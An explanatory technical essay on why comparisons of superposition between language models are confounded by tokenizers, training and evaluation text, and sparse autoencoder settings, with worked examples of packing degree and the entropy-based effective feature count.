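# How tokenizers, training data and dictionary settings confound comparisons of superposition between models

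## What a comparison of superposition between two models measures

A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer is a fixed rule that splits text into tokens from the vocabulary, a list the developers chose before training. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, whose length, m, is the layer's width.

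Researchers who study the inside of such networks usually assume that activations represent properties of the input, called features, such as whether a passage is in French or mentions a dog. They also assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the feature's value. Superposition is the representation of features along overlapping directions. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it, superposition allows a layer to represent many more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some overlap is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions, and geometry sets a lower bound on how much. Overlap causes interference, which means that reading the vector along one feature's direction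 also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active on the same token.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in small networks. They trained a network to represent five synthetic features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

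*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows why sparse features favor superposition in its own toy model. A layer that already stores m features perpendicularly can add another that points opposite to an existing one. If features fire independently with a small probability p, the gain from the extra feature is of order p, while the damage is of order p² because it occurs only when both features fire at once. For small p, the gain is therefore always larger than the damage, and the overlapping arrangement is better.

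It is less certain that large language models work this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists superposition among the core hypotheses of its field. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), the most detailed survey of the subject, leaves open whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one.

People still want to compare models. Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each input, would show less superposition than ordinary ones, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction. It is also unknown whether the share of features in superposition approaches zero as models get wider. Answering either question requires a number for each model, and that number depends on much besides the model.

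### Why polysemantic neurons do not settle the matter

A comparison of superposition could start with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, provided the layer's architecture makes the coordinates special, for example by applying an activation function to each of them separately. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires in response to many unrelated features. Its example, from earlier work on image models, is a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

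Superposition produces neurons that respond to several features, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, with f₁ along the first neuron's axis and f₂ along the second's, so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron's activation becomes 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second's becomes 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not overlap, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly. A researcher who counts features per neuron would score the original layer at one and the rotated layer at two, although they hold the same information in the same geometry.

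Training does not rule out such a rotation. In parts of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), no axis is special, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates. Neurons can also become polysemantic in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many dimensions as features, where random starting weights linked several features to the same neuron and regularisation preserved those links. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) names the tokenizer as another source, since it can split the same string differently in different contexts and leave one activation with several meanings. Some apparent polysemanticity comes from a single word form having several senses, which *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines.

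Neuron scores also depend on their settings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if its activation ranks in the top 30% for more than one class of text. In the language model GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for the two classes of a film-review dataset overlapped by more than 60%. Some overlap is expected, because two random selections of 30% would share about 30% of their members, and the two classes of review have most of their vocabulary in common. A stricter cut-off or a different pair of classes could give a very different figure for the same network.

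Inspecting neurons by eye is no more reliable. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the inputs that most strongly activate a direction have something in common. Random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as real neurons did.

### Packing degree

A rotation can change what every neuron responds to, but it leaves the angles between feature directions alone. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state their definition of superposition on those directions. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

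- **Interference.** The direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recoverability.** A single decoder, meaning a function that takes the activation vector and returns an estimate of every feature value, recovers each feature in the set to within a tolerance ε.

R² measures how well a decoder recovers a feature. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error on the feature to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder has R² = 1, and one that always predicts the feature's average has R² = 0. The recoverability condition requires R² to be at least 1 − ε.

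Shi and colleagues turn this definition into a count, the packing degree. It is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by the layer's width:

κ = (number of features in the largest qualifying set) / m

A value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular. A layer that stores m features perfectly, one per dimension, scores 0 because perpendicular features fail the interference condition. A layer with no readable features also scores 0, so a low packing degree does not necessarily indicate a poor representation.

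Computing κ requires choosing a class of permitted decoders, a tolerance, and a distribution of feature values, which includes how often each feature is active and which features are active together. The distribution matters because the error and variance in R² are both averages over inputs. Two packing degrees are comparable only if all three choices match.

An example from the same survey, small enough to check by hand, shows how much hangs on this. Take a layer with a single dimension and two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. Store them with opposite signs, so that the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. For the decoder use a ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). When neither feature or only one of them is active, both estimates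 are exact. When both are active they cancel, h is 0, and the decoder treats both as absent. This happens with probability p², and the squared error on each feature is then 1, so the mean squared error is p². The variance of a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 is p(1 − p). Hence

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

With a tolerance of 0.1, a feature needs an R² of 0.9 to qualify. On a text where each feature is active on 5% of tokens, R² is about 0.95, so both features qualify and the layer scores two features per dimension. On another text, where each is active on 20% of tokens, R² is 0.75, so neither qualifies and the score is zero, even though the weights are identical. The score changes when p crosses ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% here.

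On the denser text (p = 0.2), even the best possible decoder would raise R² only to about 0.76, because h can be 0 either when both features are active or when neither is.

The
choice of decoder and the tolerance can change the score just as much. The best linear decoder, a scaled copy of h plus a constant, reaches an R² of exactly 1/2 at every p, so under linear decoding the same layer scores zero even on the sparser text. With the ReLU decoder and p = 0.05, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.05 also brings the score to zero, because the decoder's R² of 0.947 is just below the required 0.95. The score also depends on how often the two features occur together. If they never did, the ReLU decoder would make no mistakes, and the layer would score 2 at p = 0.2 as well.

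On both texts, the opposite-sign arrangement has a lower total error than a layer that stores one feature exactly and always guesses the average of the other. At p = 0.2, its error is 2p², or 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the alternative. Yet the packing degree is 2 on one text and 0 on the other. The difference is this large partly because of the 0.9 threshold. A graded measure would change less, but it would still change, since R² itself falls from 0.95 to 0.75.

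### Describing a model and explaining a difference

Two models can get different scores under the same decoder, tolerance and text. One might then ask how much superposition each model shows on that text, which is a descriptive question, or whether the models' architecture or size produced the difference, which is a causal question.

The descriptive question includes the effects of training, so if a model packs the features of legal prose differently because it saw a lot of law in training, that difference belongs in the answer. For the causal question, a different pretraining corpus is a confound, meaning a difference between the two measurements, other than the one under study, that can produce the observed gap.

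Prieto and colleagues give good reason to take this confound seriously, though only at toy scale. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on text from WikiText-103. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of text. The network arranged the words according to which ones occurred together. The twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lined up with the months it tends to occur with. Interference was partly useful, since the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The correlations between month words in the corpus already had this circular structure. A corpus with different correlations should therefore produce different overlaps, even in a network with the same width and architecture.

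Their results also show how easily the effects of size and training settings can be confused. Words clustered by meaning in a network of 200 dimensions, but the clusters weakened at 800 dimensions. They came back when the authors added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If one model had clusters and another had none, the difference could come from width, weight decay or corpus, and the geometry alone would not be enough to determine which.

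In a still smaller experiment from the same paper, Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features whose correlations run in a circle, then trained the same kind of ReLU network on it at several widths. Below six dimensions, the network reproduced the circle. From six to ten, it stored features in opposite pairs. At twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so none overlapped. Only the width varied, so we can attribute these differences to it. Published language models rarely allow such a causal comparison, because two of them usually differ in corpus, tokenizer, width and training recipe at once.

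Even a packing degree above 1 would not identify the cause of superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. Features can share directions because the model has too few dimensions, but accidents of initialisation can also produce polysemantic units when dimensions are plentiful. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

### What else can differ in a trained model

In a toy model the researcher chose the features and can look up their directions. In a trained language model both are unknown, and Shi and colleagues found no packing degree reported for any of the trained networks they surveyed. Researchers have to estimate features first, and the common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. From an activation vector h it computes

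z = σ(Uh + b), and from that the reconstruction Dz + c

where σ is an activation function such as the ReLU, and training sets the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c. The entries of z are the latents. There are n of them, usually many more than m, and their average number active per token goes by the name L0. Training trades the squared error of the reconstruction against the sparsity of z. Each column of D is a candidate for a feature direction. The step from h to z is the part that does the work of a decoder in the packing degree, although practitioners call it the SAE's encoder.

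A latent may or may not match a feature of the model, and n is a setting that the researcher picks. One SAE for the model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever activate. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. Scores that avoid counting latents outright, such as the effective feature count, which rests on how evenly activation spreads over the latents, still start from a dictionary that somebody had to configure. ("Dictionary" is the usual word for an SAE's set of directions.)

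The table sets out what can differ between two such measurements, and what each difference means for the descriptive and the causal question.

| What can differ | What it affects | How much superposition on this text? | Did size or architecture cause the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer width, architecture | Room for features; the divisor in the score | Part of the model | The suspected cause |
| Pretraining text | Which features the model learns, and their directions | Part of the model | Confound |
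| Initialisation, weight decay | How features share directions and neurons | Part of the model | Confound |
| Tokenizer and vocabulary | What piece of text one activation vector stands for | Part of the model | Confound |
| Evaluation text | How often features are active, and which ones together | Part of the question | Confound |
| Dictionary: type, width, L0, training text | Which latents exist, and how many are active | Confound | Confound |
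| Scoring rule: decoder, tolerance, unit counted | What passes as a recovered feature | Confound | Confound |

The choice of dictionary can matter a great deal in practice. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that latents that respond to only one token were 46 times rarer in LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for a Llama model, than in GemmaScope, at a similar model size of 8 to 9 billion parameters. It is hard to attribute this gap to the models, because SAE families for the same base model also gave different results when the study removed such latents. The same-model comparison measured causal effects, not counts, so it does not prove that the SAEs produced the 46-fold gap.

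The evaluation text can change the figures even when the model and layer stay the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured the share of a latent's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. The share was generally lower on s1K, a set of reasoning problems, than on a second dataset of step-by-step reasoning. The comparison covers only the top-ranked latents in each configuration, so some of the change may come from differences in which latents were selected.

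## Counting features by the entropy of SAE activations

Calculating a packing degree requires a list of the features in a layer, and nobody has such a list for a trained language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that doesn't need one. The superposition score, F/m, is the effective feature count F, calculated from the latents of an SAE, divided by the layer's width m.

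### From activations to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and collect the activation vectors of one layer.
2. Train an SAE on these vectors, or take a published one, and record the activation of every latent on every input.
3. Add up each latent's activation over all inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the latent's share, pᵢ.
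4. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is larger the more evenly the activation spreads.
5. Take F = exp(H(p)) and divide it by m.

If one latent has all the activation, F is 1. If all n latents have equal shares, F is n. In between, F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same formula for the effective number of species in a habitat. For two latents with 90% and 10% of the activation, H is 0.325 and F is 1.38, whereas a plain count of active latents is 2. Latents that fire rarely or weakly add little to F, so the researcher does not have to choose a threshold for which latents count.

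Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so they take an F/m above 1 to mean superposition. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, but that theorem is about the average code length for symbols that arrive one at a time, whereas a layer carries several features at once. In their own example, a network with 1,000 interpretable features might have an F of only 50 because most of them activate rarely. A layer of 50 neurons would then have an F/m of 1, but its features would still overlap because 50 neurons cannot hold 1,000 perpendicular directions.

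The score can also differ from the packing degree in the one-dimensional layer from the previous section, which stores two features with opposite signs. In an SAE with one latent for each sign, the two latents have equal shares of the activation whether the features are active on 5% or 20% of tokens. F/m is therefore 2 in both cases, while the packing degree at a tolerance of 0.1 falls from 2 at 5% to 0 at 20%. On a text where one latent gets 90% of the activation, F/m would be 1.38 with the same weights. F depends on how evenly the activation is split between latents on the evaluation text, and it doesn't test whether the features can be read back.

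The shares also depend on how the SAE was trained. The paper's SAEs minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a strength, λ, that the researcher sets. If a latent's direction has length 1 and the other latents stay fixed, the loss is lowest when the latent's activation equals the projection of the remaining error onto its direction, minus λ/2 (or zero if that is negative). The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every active latent. At λ = 0.1, an activation of 1 becomes 0.95, but one of 0.1 becomes 0.05. Weak latents lose a larger fraction, so their shares shrink as λ grows. The paper reasons that a latent must improve the reconstruction enough to justify its activation, and its appendix derives a formula in which activation is inversely proportional to λ, but that formula does not follow from the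 loss.

### How splitting raises the count

A wider dictionary can divide one feature among several narrower latents, which is called feature splitting. Suppose an SAE has four latents with equal shares, so that H = ln 4 and F = 4. A second SAE for the same layer replaces one of them, which fires on any mention of a dog, with two latents. One fires on dogs in English text and the other on dogs in French text, and the evaluation text contains equal amounts of both. The shares are now 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is

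H = 3 × (1/4) ln 4 + 2 × (1/8) ln 8 ≈ 1.56

and F is about 4.76. The count has risen by 19%, although the model is unchanged.

Splitting a latent with share p into k equal parts multiplies F by k^p. Splitting one of the four equal latents in two therefore multiplies F by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Splitting all four in two doubles F from 4 to 8.

The usual training objective does not prevent this. According to *Interpretability as Compression*, SAEs optimised only for reconstruction and sparsity tend towards extremely wide and sparse dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found no bend in the curve of sparsity against accuracy that would mark a natural place to stop. The paper takes this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but says that confirming it would take many more experiments.

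The type of SAE also matters. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several types on the language model Pythia-160M with about 32 latents active per token. ReLU SAEs had 247 duplicated latents on average, while TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, had 15. Two duplicates that divide one latent's activation equally raise F just as splitting does. If such pairs held 10% of all activation, F would be about 7% too high.

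### Tests on small networks

Bereska and colleagues first tested the score where they could inspect the features. They trained 100 toy networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, each compressing 20 synthetic features into 5 neurons. The probability that a feature was absent ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% across the networks. In each network, every feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. They computed reference values from the networks' weights, which show how the features overlap. They then collected 10,000 activation vectors per network, trained an SAE with 40 latents on them at λ = 0.1, and calculated F/m from the SAE alone.

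The SAE-based scores correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights, when applied to the SAE, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

This is good evidence that the score can order networks by superposition. It is weaker evidence of the score's absolute level, because r would be the same if every score were doubled. The networks also covered almost the whole range of sparsity, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among networks that differ only slightly. All 100 had the same width and number of input features.

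The correlation stayed high for most settings as λ varied from 0.001 to 10, the number of input features from 8 to 32, and the dictionary width from 2 to 32 times the layer width. It fell at λ = 10, where the penalty suppressed features. It also fell for toy networks too small or too large to train reliably, for dictionaries too narrow to hold the features, and for very wide dictionaries, where features split.

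A second experiment tested whether F levels off as the dictionary grows. The networks learned three parity tasks. Each input had 12 data bits, four per task, and three control bits that selected one task. The network had to say whether the number of ones among that task's four bits was odd. This limits how many meaningful features a network could need. The authors took networks with 64 hidden neurons and trained SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents at four penalties:

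| Penalty λ | Behaviour of F as the dictionary grew |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Kept growing over the whole range |
| 0.1 and 1 | Levelled off |
| 10 | Features suppressed |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that F measures the structure of the network when λ is at least 0.1 but below 10, and that its growth at λ = 0.01 comes from splitting. Their explanation of the growth is convincing, since the task does not become more complicated when the SAE gets wider. The claim about structure needs more caution, because a plateau shows only that extra latents no longer change the count at that penalty. The SAE could still merge features or divide them in the same wrong way at every width. The useful range of λ also comes from one small task, and the experiment does not show where it would lie for a language model.

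### The count for Pythia-70M

The paper's only language model is Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and 512-dimensional activations. The paper uses SAEs published by Marks and colleagues, each with 32,768 latents, or 64 per activation dimension. That is twice the largest ratio in the toy tests, where very wide dictionaries had already weakened the correlation. The input text consists of 20,000 samples from the Pile, a large public corpus, each cut to 512 characters.

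The paper reports an F far above the layer width in the early layers, with a peak at "MLP 1". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 5, so "MLP 1" may be the second MLP. About 21,000 of the SAE latents at MLP 1 were active on the sample, and the text gives F as 5,600, which is 11 per dimension. F is much lower than the number of active latents because activation is spread unevenly over them.

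However, the caption of the accompanying figure puts the peak for the same MLP at 10,000 features, or 20 per dimension, and the main text repeats the factor of 20 one paragraph after giving 5,600. The paper does not explain this 1.8-fold difference, and the two counts cannot both be the F of the same layer on the same data. Anyone comparing another model with Pythia-70M would have to recompute the count first, because a model with 15 effective features per dimension would rank above Pythia-70M on the lower count and below it on the higher one.

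The sample size raises a similar problem. The paper reports that F stopped changing after about 20,000 samples, but its appendix also gives 20,000 as the total. If both numbers count the same thing, the curve levelled off where the data ended, and only a longer run could confirm the plateau. The paper repeats the measurement with three random seeds, which changed the draw of text but not the SAEs, so the spread between seeds doesn't include variation between trained dictionaries.

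The dictionaries may also have been trained on a different version of the model. Bereska and colleagues name their model only as Pythia-70M. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists a release of ReLU SAEs under the account name saprmarks, probably the ones they used, as dictionaries for Pythia-70M-deduped, which EleutherAI trained on a corpus without duplicate documents. If Bereska and colleagues ran the ordinary version, they applied the SAEs to activations from a model the SAEs had not been trained on.

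Across the whole model, the MLPs had the highest counts and the attention blocks the lowest, with the residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer) in between. The counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again before a final decline. The paper cites studies of intrinsic dimension, which estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe a set of activations, that also find a peak in the early to middle layers. The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns only how the counts change from layer to layer, and would hold even if the counts themselves were much too high or too low.

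### Whether identical settings are enough

Bereska and colleagues accept that F depends on the dictionary and recommend using it only for comparisons. They claim that "networks analyzed under identical configurations yield meaningful relative differences", because changing the configuration shifts all the measurements systematically.

The ratio of two models' feature counts is right only if the dictionary inflates or deflates both counts by the same factor, and identical settings do not guarantee this. Suppose two models have the same true F, and an SAE recipe splits some latents of each into two equal parts. If the latents that split hold 20% of the activation in the first model and 80% in the second, the recipe multiplies the measured F by 1.15 in the first and by 1.74 in the second. The second model then appears to have 52% more features. This kind of error can distort the gap between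 two models and even reverse their order.

The parity experiment does not rule this out. It varied the dictionary for networks of one size, and the paper does not report whether a difference between two networks stayed the same across dictionaries. The toy experiment comes closer to testing this, since the order of its 100 networks stayed mostly correct over a range of settings. Those networks differed in input sparsity but had the same width and number of features.

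The effect of a given L1 penalty coefficient λ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all of a layer's activation vectors and latents by 10 makes the squared error 100 times larger but the penalty only 10 times larger. An SAE with λ = 0.1 on the larger activations therefore has the same optimum, apart from scale, as one with λ = 0.01 on the original ones. In the parity networks, F never levelled off at λ = 0.01. Two ReLU networks can differ in this way and still compute the same function if one has weights and biases into the hidden layer that are 10 times larger and weights out of it that are 10 times smaller.

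Some researchers correct for scale before training the SAE. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared image models that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs altered to cause mistakes. The strength of the attacks differed between models, and their activations differed slightly too, so the study standardised each model's activations using that model's own mean and standard deviation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) rescaled each activation vector of the language model Mistral 7B to a length of 64. Such corrections remove differences in overall scale, but two models can still split their features differently, and the same λ can still produce a different L0 in each.

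The claim is most plausible for comparisons between versions of one network on the same inputs. For example, Bereska and colleagues measured F in a small network as it learned addition modulo 53, and F dropped sharply when the network began to solve problems outside its training set. Width, inputs and task were constant, so they cannot explain the drop, but a change in activation scale during training could.

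In their work on adversarial training, they also divided each network's feature count by the count for the same architecture without adversarial training, so any error that scales both counts by the same factor cancels out. The networks ranged from 8 to 512 hidden neurons. On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice the baseline, and on ten-class tasks it lowered F by up to 60%. Because each comparison is within one architecture, these results do not show that a raw F/m from an 8-neuron network is comparable with one from a 512-neuron network.

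Their own list of limitations gives several reasons to doubt comparisons between models that differ more. They write that a different initialisation or training procedure may give a different count for the same network, so a gap between two models is meaningful only if it is larger than the gap between repeated SAEs for one model. They also note that artificial latents, which play no role in the network's computation, can inflate F, while poor reconstruction may deflate it. F doesn't include reconstruction error, so it describes only the part of the activation that the SAE captures. The size of that part depends heavily on the sparsity penalty. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), raising the sparsity weight from 0.4 to 1.8 for a Pythia-160M dictionary of 8,192 latents cut the variance it explained from 75% to 53%. Values of F from two such dictionaries would describe quite different amounts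 of the model's activity.

Two layers of different width m cannot share both the dictionary width n and the ratio n/m, which is the upper limit on F/m, so it is unclear what it would mean to use the same dictionary for both. Shi and colleagues found no dictionary width that existing studies single out as correct, so there is no neutral choice.

Different training corpora cause another conflict. Bereska and colleagues advise collecting SAE activations on text that generally resembles the network's training data. If one model learned mostly from code and another mostly from news, a researcher can follow this advice or give both models the same text, but cannot do both. The choice of inputs can affect the count even for a single network. When Bereska and colleagues measured image networks on ordinary and adversarially altered inputs, the gap in F was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial,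 and they could not predict which.

The tokenizer can change F even when the features, the text and the dictionary width stay the same. For example, a text might have 1,000 words, 100 of them medical, and two models might each have one latent for medical words and one for all others. Each latent has an activation of 1 on every token of its kind. The first model's tokenizer keeps every word whole, so the shares are 10% and 90%, and F is 1.38. The second model's tokenizer splits each medical word into three tokens, so the medical latent fires on 300 tokens and the other on 900. The shares are then 25% and 75%, and F is 1.75, which is 27% higher.

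## Dictionary width when the models differ in size

A researcher must also choose the dictionary width n for each model before calculating F/m. If n is the same for two models, the SAE may reconstruct the larger model's activations less well, in which case F covers a smaller part of what that model represents.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs trained on a series of OpenAI models that includes GPT-4. The models share an architecture and a training setup but differ in size, which removes several of the usual confounds. The team trained TopK SAEs, with k active latents per token, on a layer five-sixths of the way through each model. They rescaled every activation vector to length 1 and divided the SAE's squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. With k at 32, the larger models needed more latents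 to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, giving a worse scaling exponent.

If the exponent differs between models, no fixed ratio of dictionary widths keeps their errors equal. Suppose a dictionary of n latents has an error of n^−0.20 for a small model and n^−0.16 for a large one. To match the error of 4,096 latents on the small model, the large model needs 32,768, or 8 times as many. To match 65,536 latents, it needs 1,048,576, or 16 times as many.

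The OpenAI experiment shows that larger models' activations are harder to rebuild from 32 latents. Larger models may also represent more features, but the experiment doesn't establish that. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used 16,384 latents for each of three sizes of DINOv3, a family of image models. The larger models' activations were again harder to reconstruct, yet their latents matched labelled visual concepts better. All three models were trained to imitate the same larger model, so the paper conjectures that they hold the same set of concepts. If so, reconstruction got harder without any increase in the number of concepts. However, the paper plots raw error, which also depends on the scale of the activations, so this is weaker evidence about model size than the OpenAI result.

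### What extra latents buy

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the normalised error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula is easier to read in the form

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^−a(k) + B(k)

where A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k), a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k and B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

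The first term is the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Its exponent a(k) comes from β_n and γ. Because γ is negative, a rises from 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.22 at k = 128, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. In any dictionary with more than about 500 latents, γ outweighs the positive β_k, so more active latents improve reconstruction. The second term, B(k), is the error that remains however wide the dictionary is. It falls slowly as k rises.

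At k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.47 for 32,768 latents and about 0.36 for 1,048,576 latents. The floor accounts for 0.20 of the error in both cases. Using 32 times as many latents therefore reduces the total error by only about a quarter. Each doubling of the number of latents reduces the error above the floor by about 11%, so halving it would require about 71 times as many latents.

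Because the curve is so flat, a small difference in how compressible two models' activations are could produce a large difference in the number of latents needed to reach a given error. If a second model had the same exponent and floor but a first term 10% larger at every width, it would need about 80% more latents to match the first model's error.

The formula describes one layer of one model and has no term for model size. It also holds only while k is small compared with the layer width, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that width. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor on reconstruction error, since an arbitrarily large SAE could reconstruct its input perfectly. They tentatively explain the floor by suggesting that some of the activation has little structure. In a test on random noise in 768 dimensions, the exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2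 small, whose activations have a similar number of dimensions. A model with noisier activations would therefore also need more latents.

Comparing errors between dictionaries of different widths can be misleading, because a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could have a latent for every possible activation vector, so it would reconstruct every activation without revealing any structure.

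### Same width or same expansion factor

Researchers commonly set the dictionary width n by one of two rules. The first multiplies the layer width by an expansion factor. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes this as the common practice and uses a factor of 4 on a layer of width 4,096, which gives 16,384 latents. The second rule gives every model the same n. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) follows it for 90 SAEs on three base models, each with 16,384 latents unless stated otherwise.

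Cost can influence the choice of dictionary width. The radiology study got its best reconstruction with a factor of 16 but used 4, partly to limit the cost of having a language model write an explanation for every latent.

The choice of rule limits the superposition score. Since the logarithm is concave, the entropy H = Σ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) cannot exceed ln(Σ pᵢ · 1/pᵢ), which is ln n when all n latents fire. F therefore cannot exceed n, and F/m cannot exceed the expansion factor n/m. Latents that never fire on the evaluation text drop out of the sum and lower the limit.

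For layers of width 768, as in GPT-2 small, and 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Latents at m = 768 | Latents at m = 4,096 | Highest possible F/m at m = 768 | Highest possible F/m at m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor of 8 | 6,144 | 32,768 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed width of 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 | about 43 | 8 |

Suppose both layers have 20 effective features per dimension. With a fixed width of 32,768, the narrow layer can correctly score 20, but the wide one cannot score above 8, so the larger model would appear to use less superposition even though the two are equal. With an expansion factor of 8, neither layer can score above 8, so the comparison would hide the difference between a layer with 20 effective features per dimension and one with 40.

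The rule can also matter well below the limit. In Pythia-70M, the lower of the two published counts was about a sixth of the dictionary width. If F were a sixth of n in every model, the narrow layer would score 7.1 and the wide one 1.3 with 32,768 latents each, but both would score 1.3 with an expansion factor of 8. The rule alone would then determine whether superposition appeared to fall steeply with model size or stay the same.

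If F has levelled off in both dictionaries, the rule for setting widths makes no difference. With a stable F of 1,000 in each model, the scores are 1.3 and 0.24 under either rule. A researcher can check whether F has levelled off by training dictionaries of several widths on both models. If F is still rising with n, using a fixed width means assuming that both models need equally many latents, which the OpenAI result contradicts. Using a fixed expansion factor means assuming that the number needed grows in proportion to m. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents, but they did not find proportional growth, and their worse exponent for larger models makes it unlikely to hold at every level of error. Choosing widths by reconstruction quality, as matched sparsity frontiers do, avoids both assumptions.

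### Counts of live latents

Some researchers count only live latents, those that still activate after training. This excludes unused capacity, but the count still depends on the dictionary's size and training.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Only 7% of them were dead, which leaves about 15 million alive, compared with 12 million in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The two teams used different training recipes, and neither count can exceed the width its team picked, so the counts don't show that GPT-4 has a quarter more features than Claude 3 Sonnet.

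Even for one layer of one model, the training recipe can change the number of live latents almost tenfold. To reduce dead latents, Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. In a test on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, up to 90% were dead without these techniques, which would leave about 200,000 alive. With the auxiliary loss, almost none were dead by the end of training.

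The number of dead latents also depends on the definition of "dead". Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 32 active per token, the average latent fires about once in 1,000 tokens. With 16 million latents, it fires about once in 500,000. Many latents fire much less often than the average, so more of them fall below a fixed cut-off in a wide dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found that some latents classed as dead still fired occasionally, but too rarely to be caught in its detection window.

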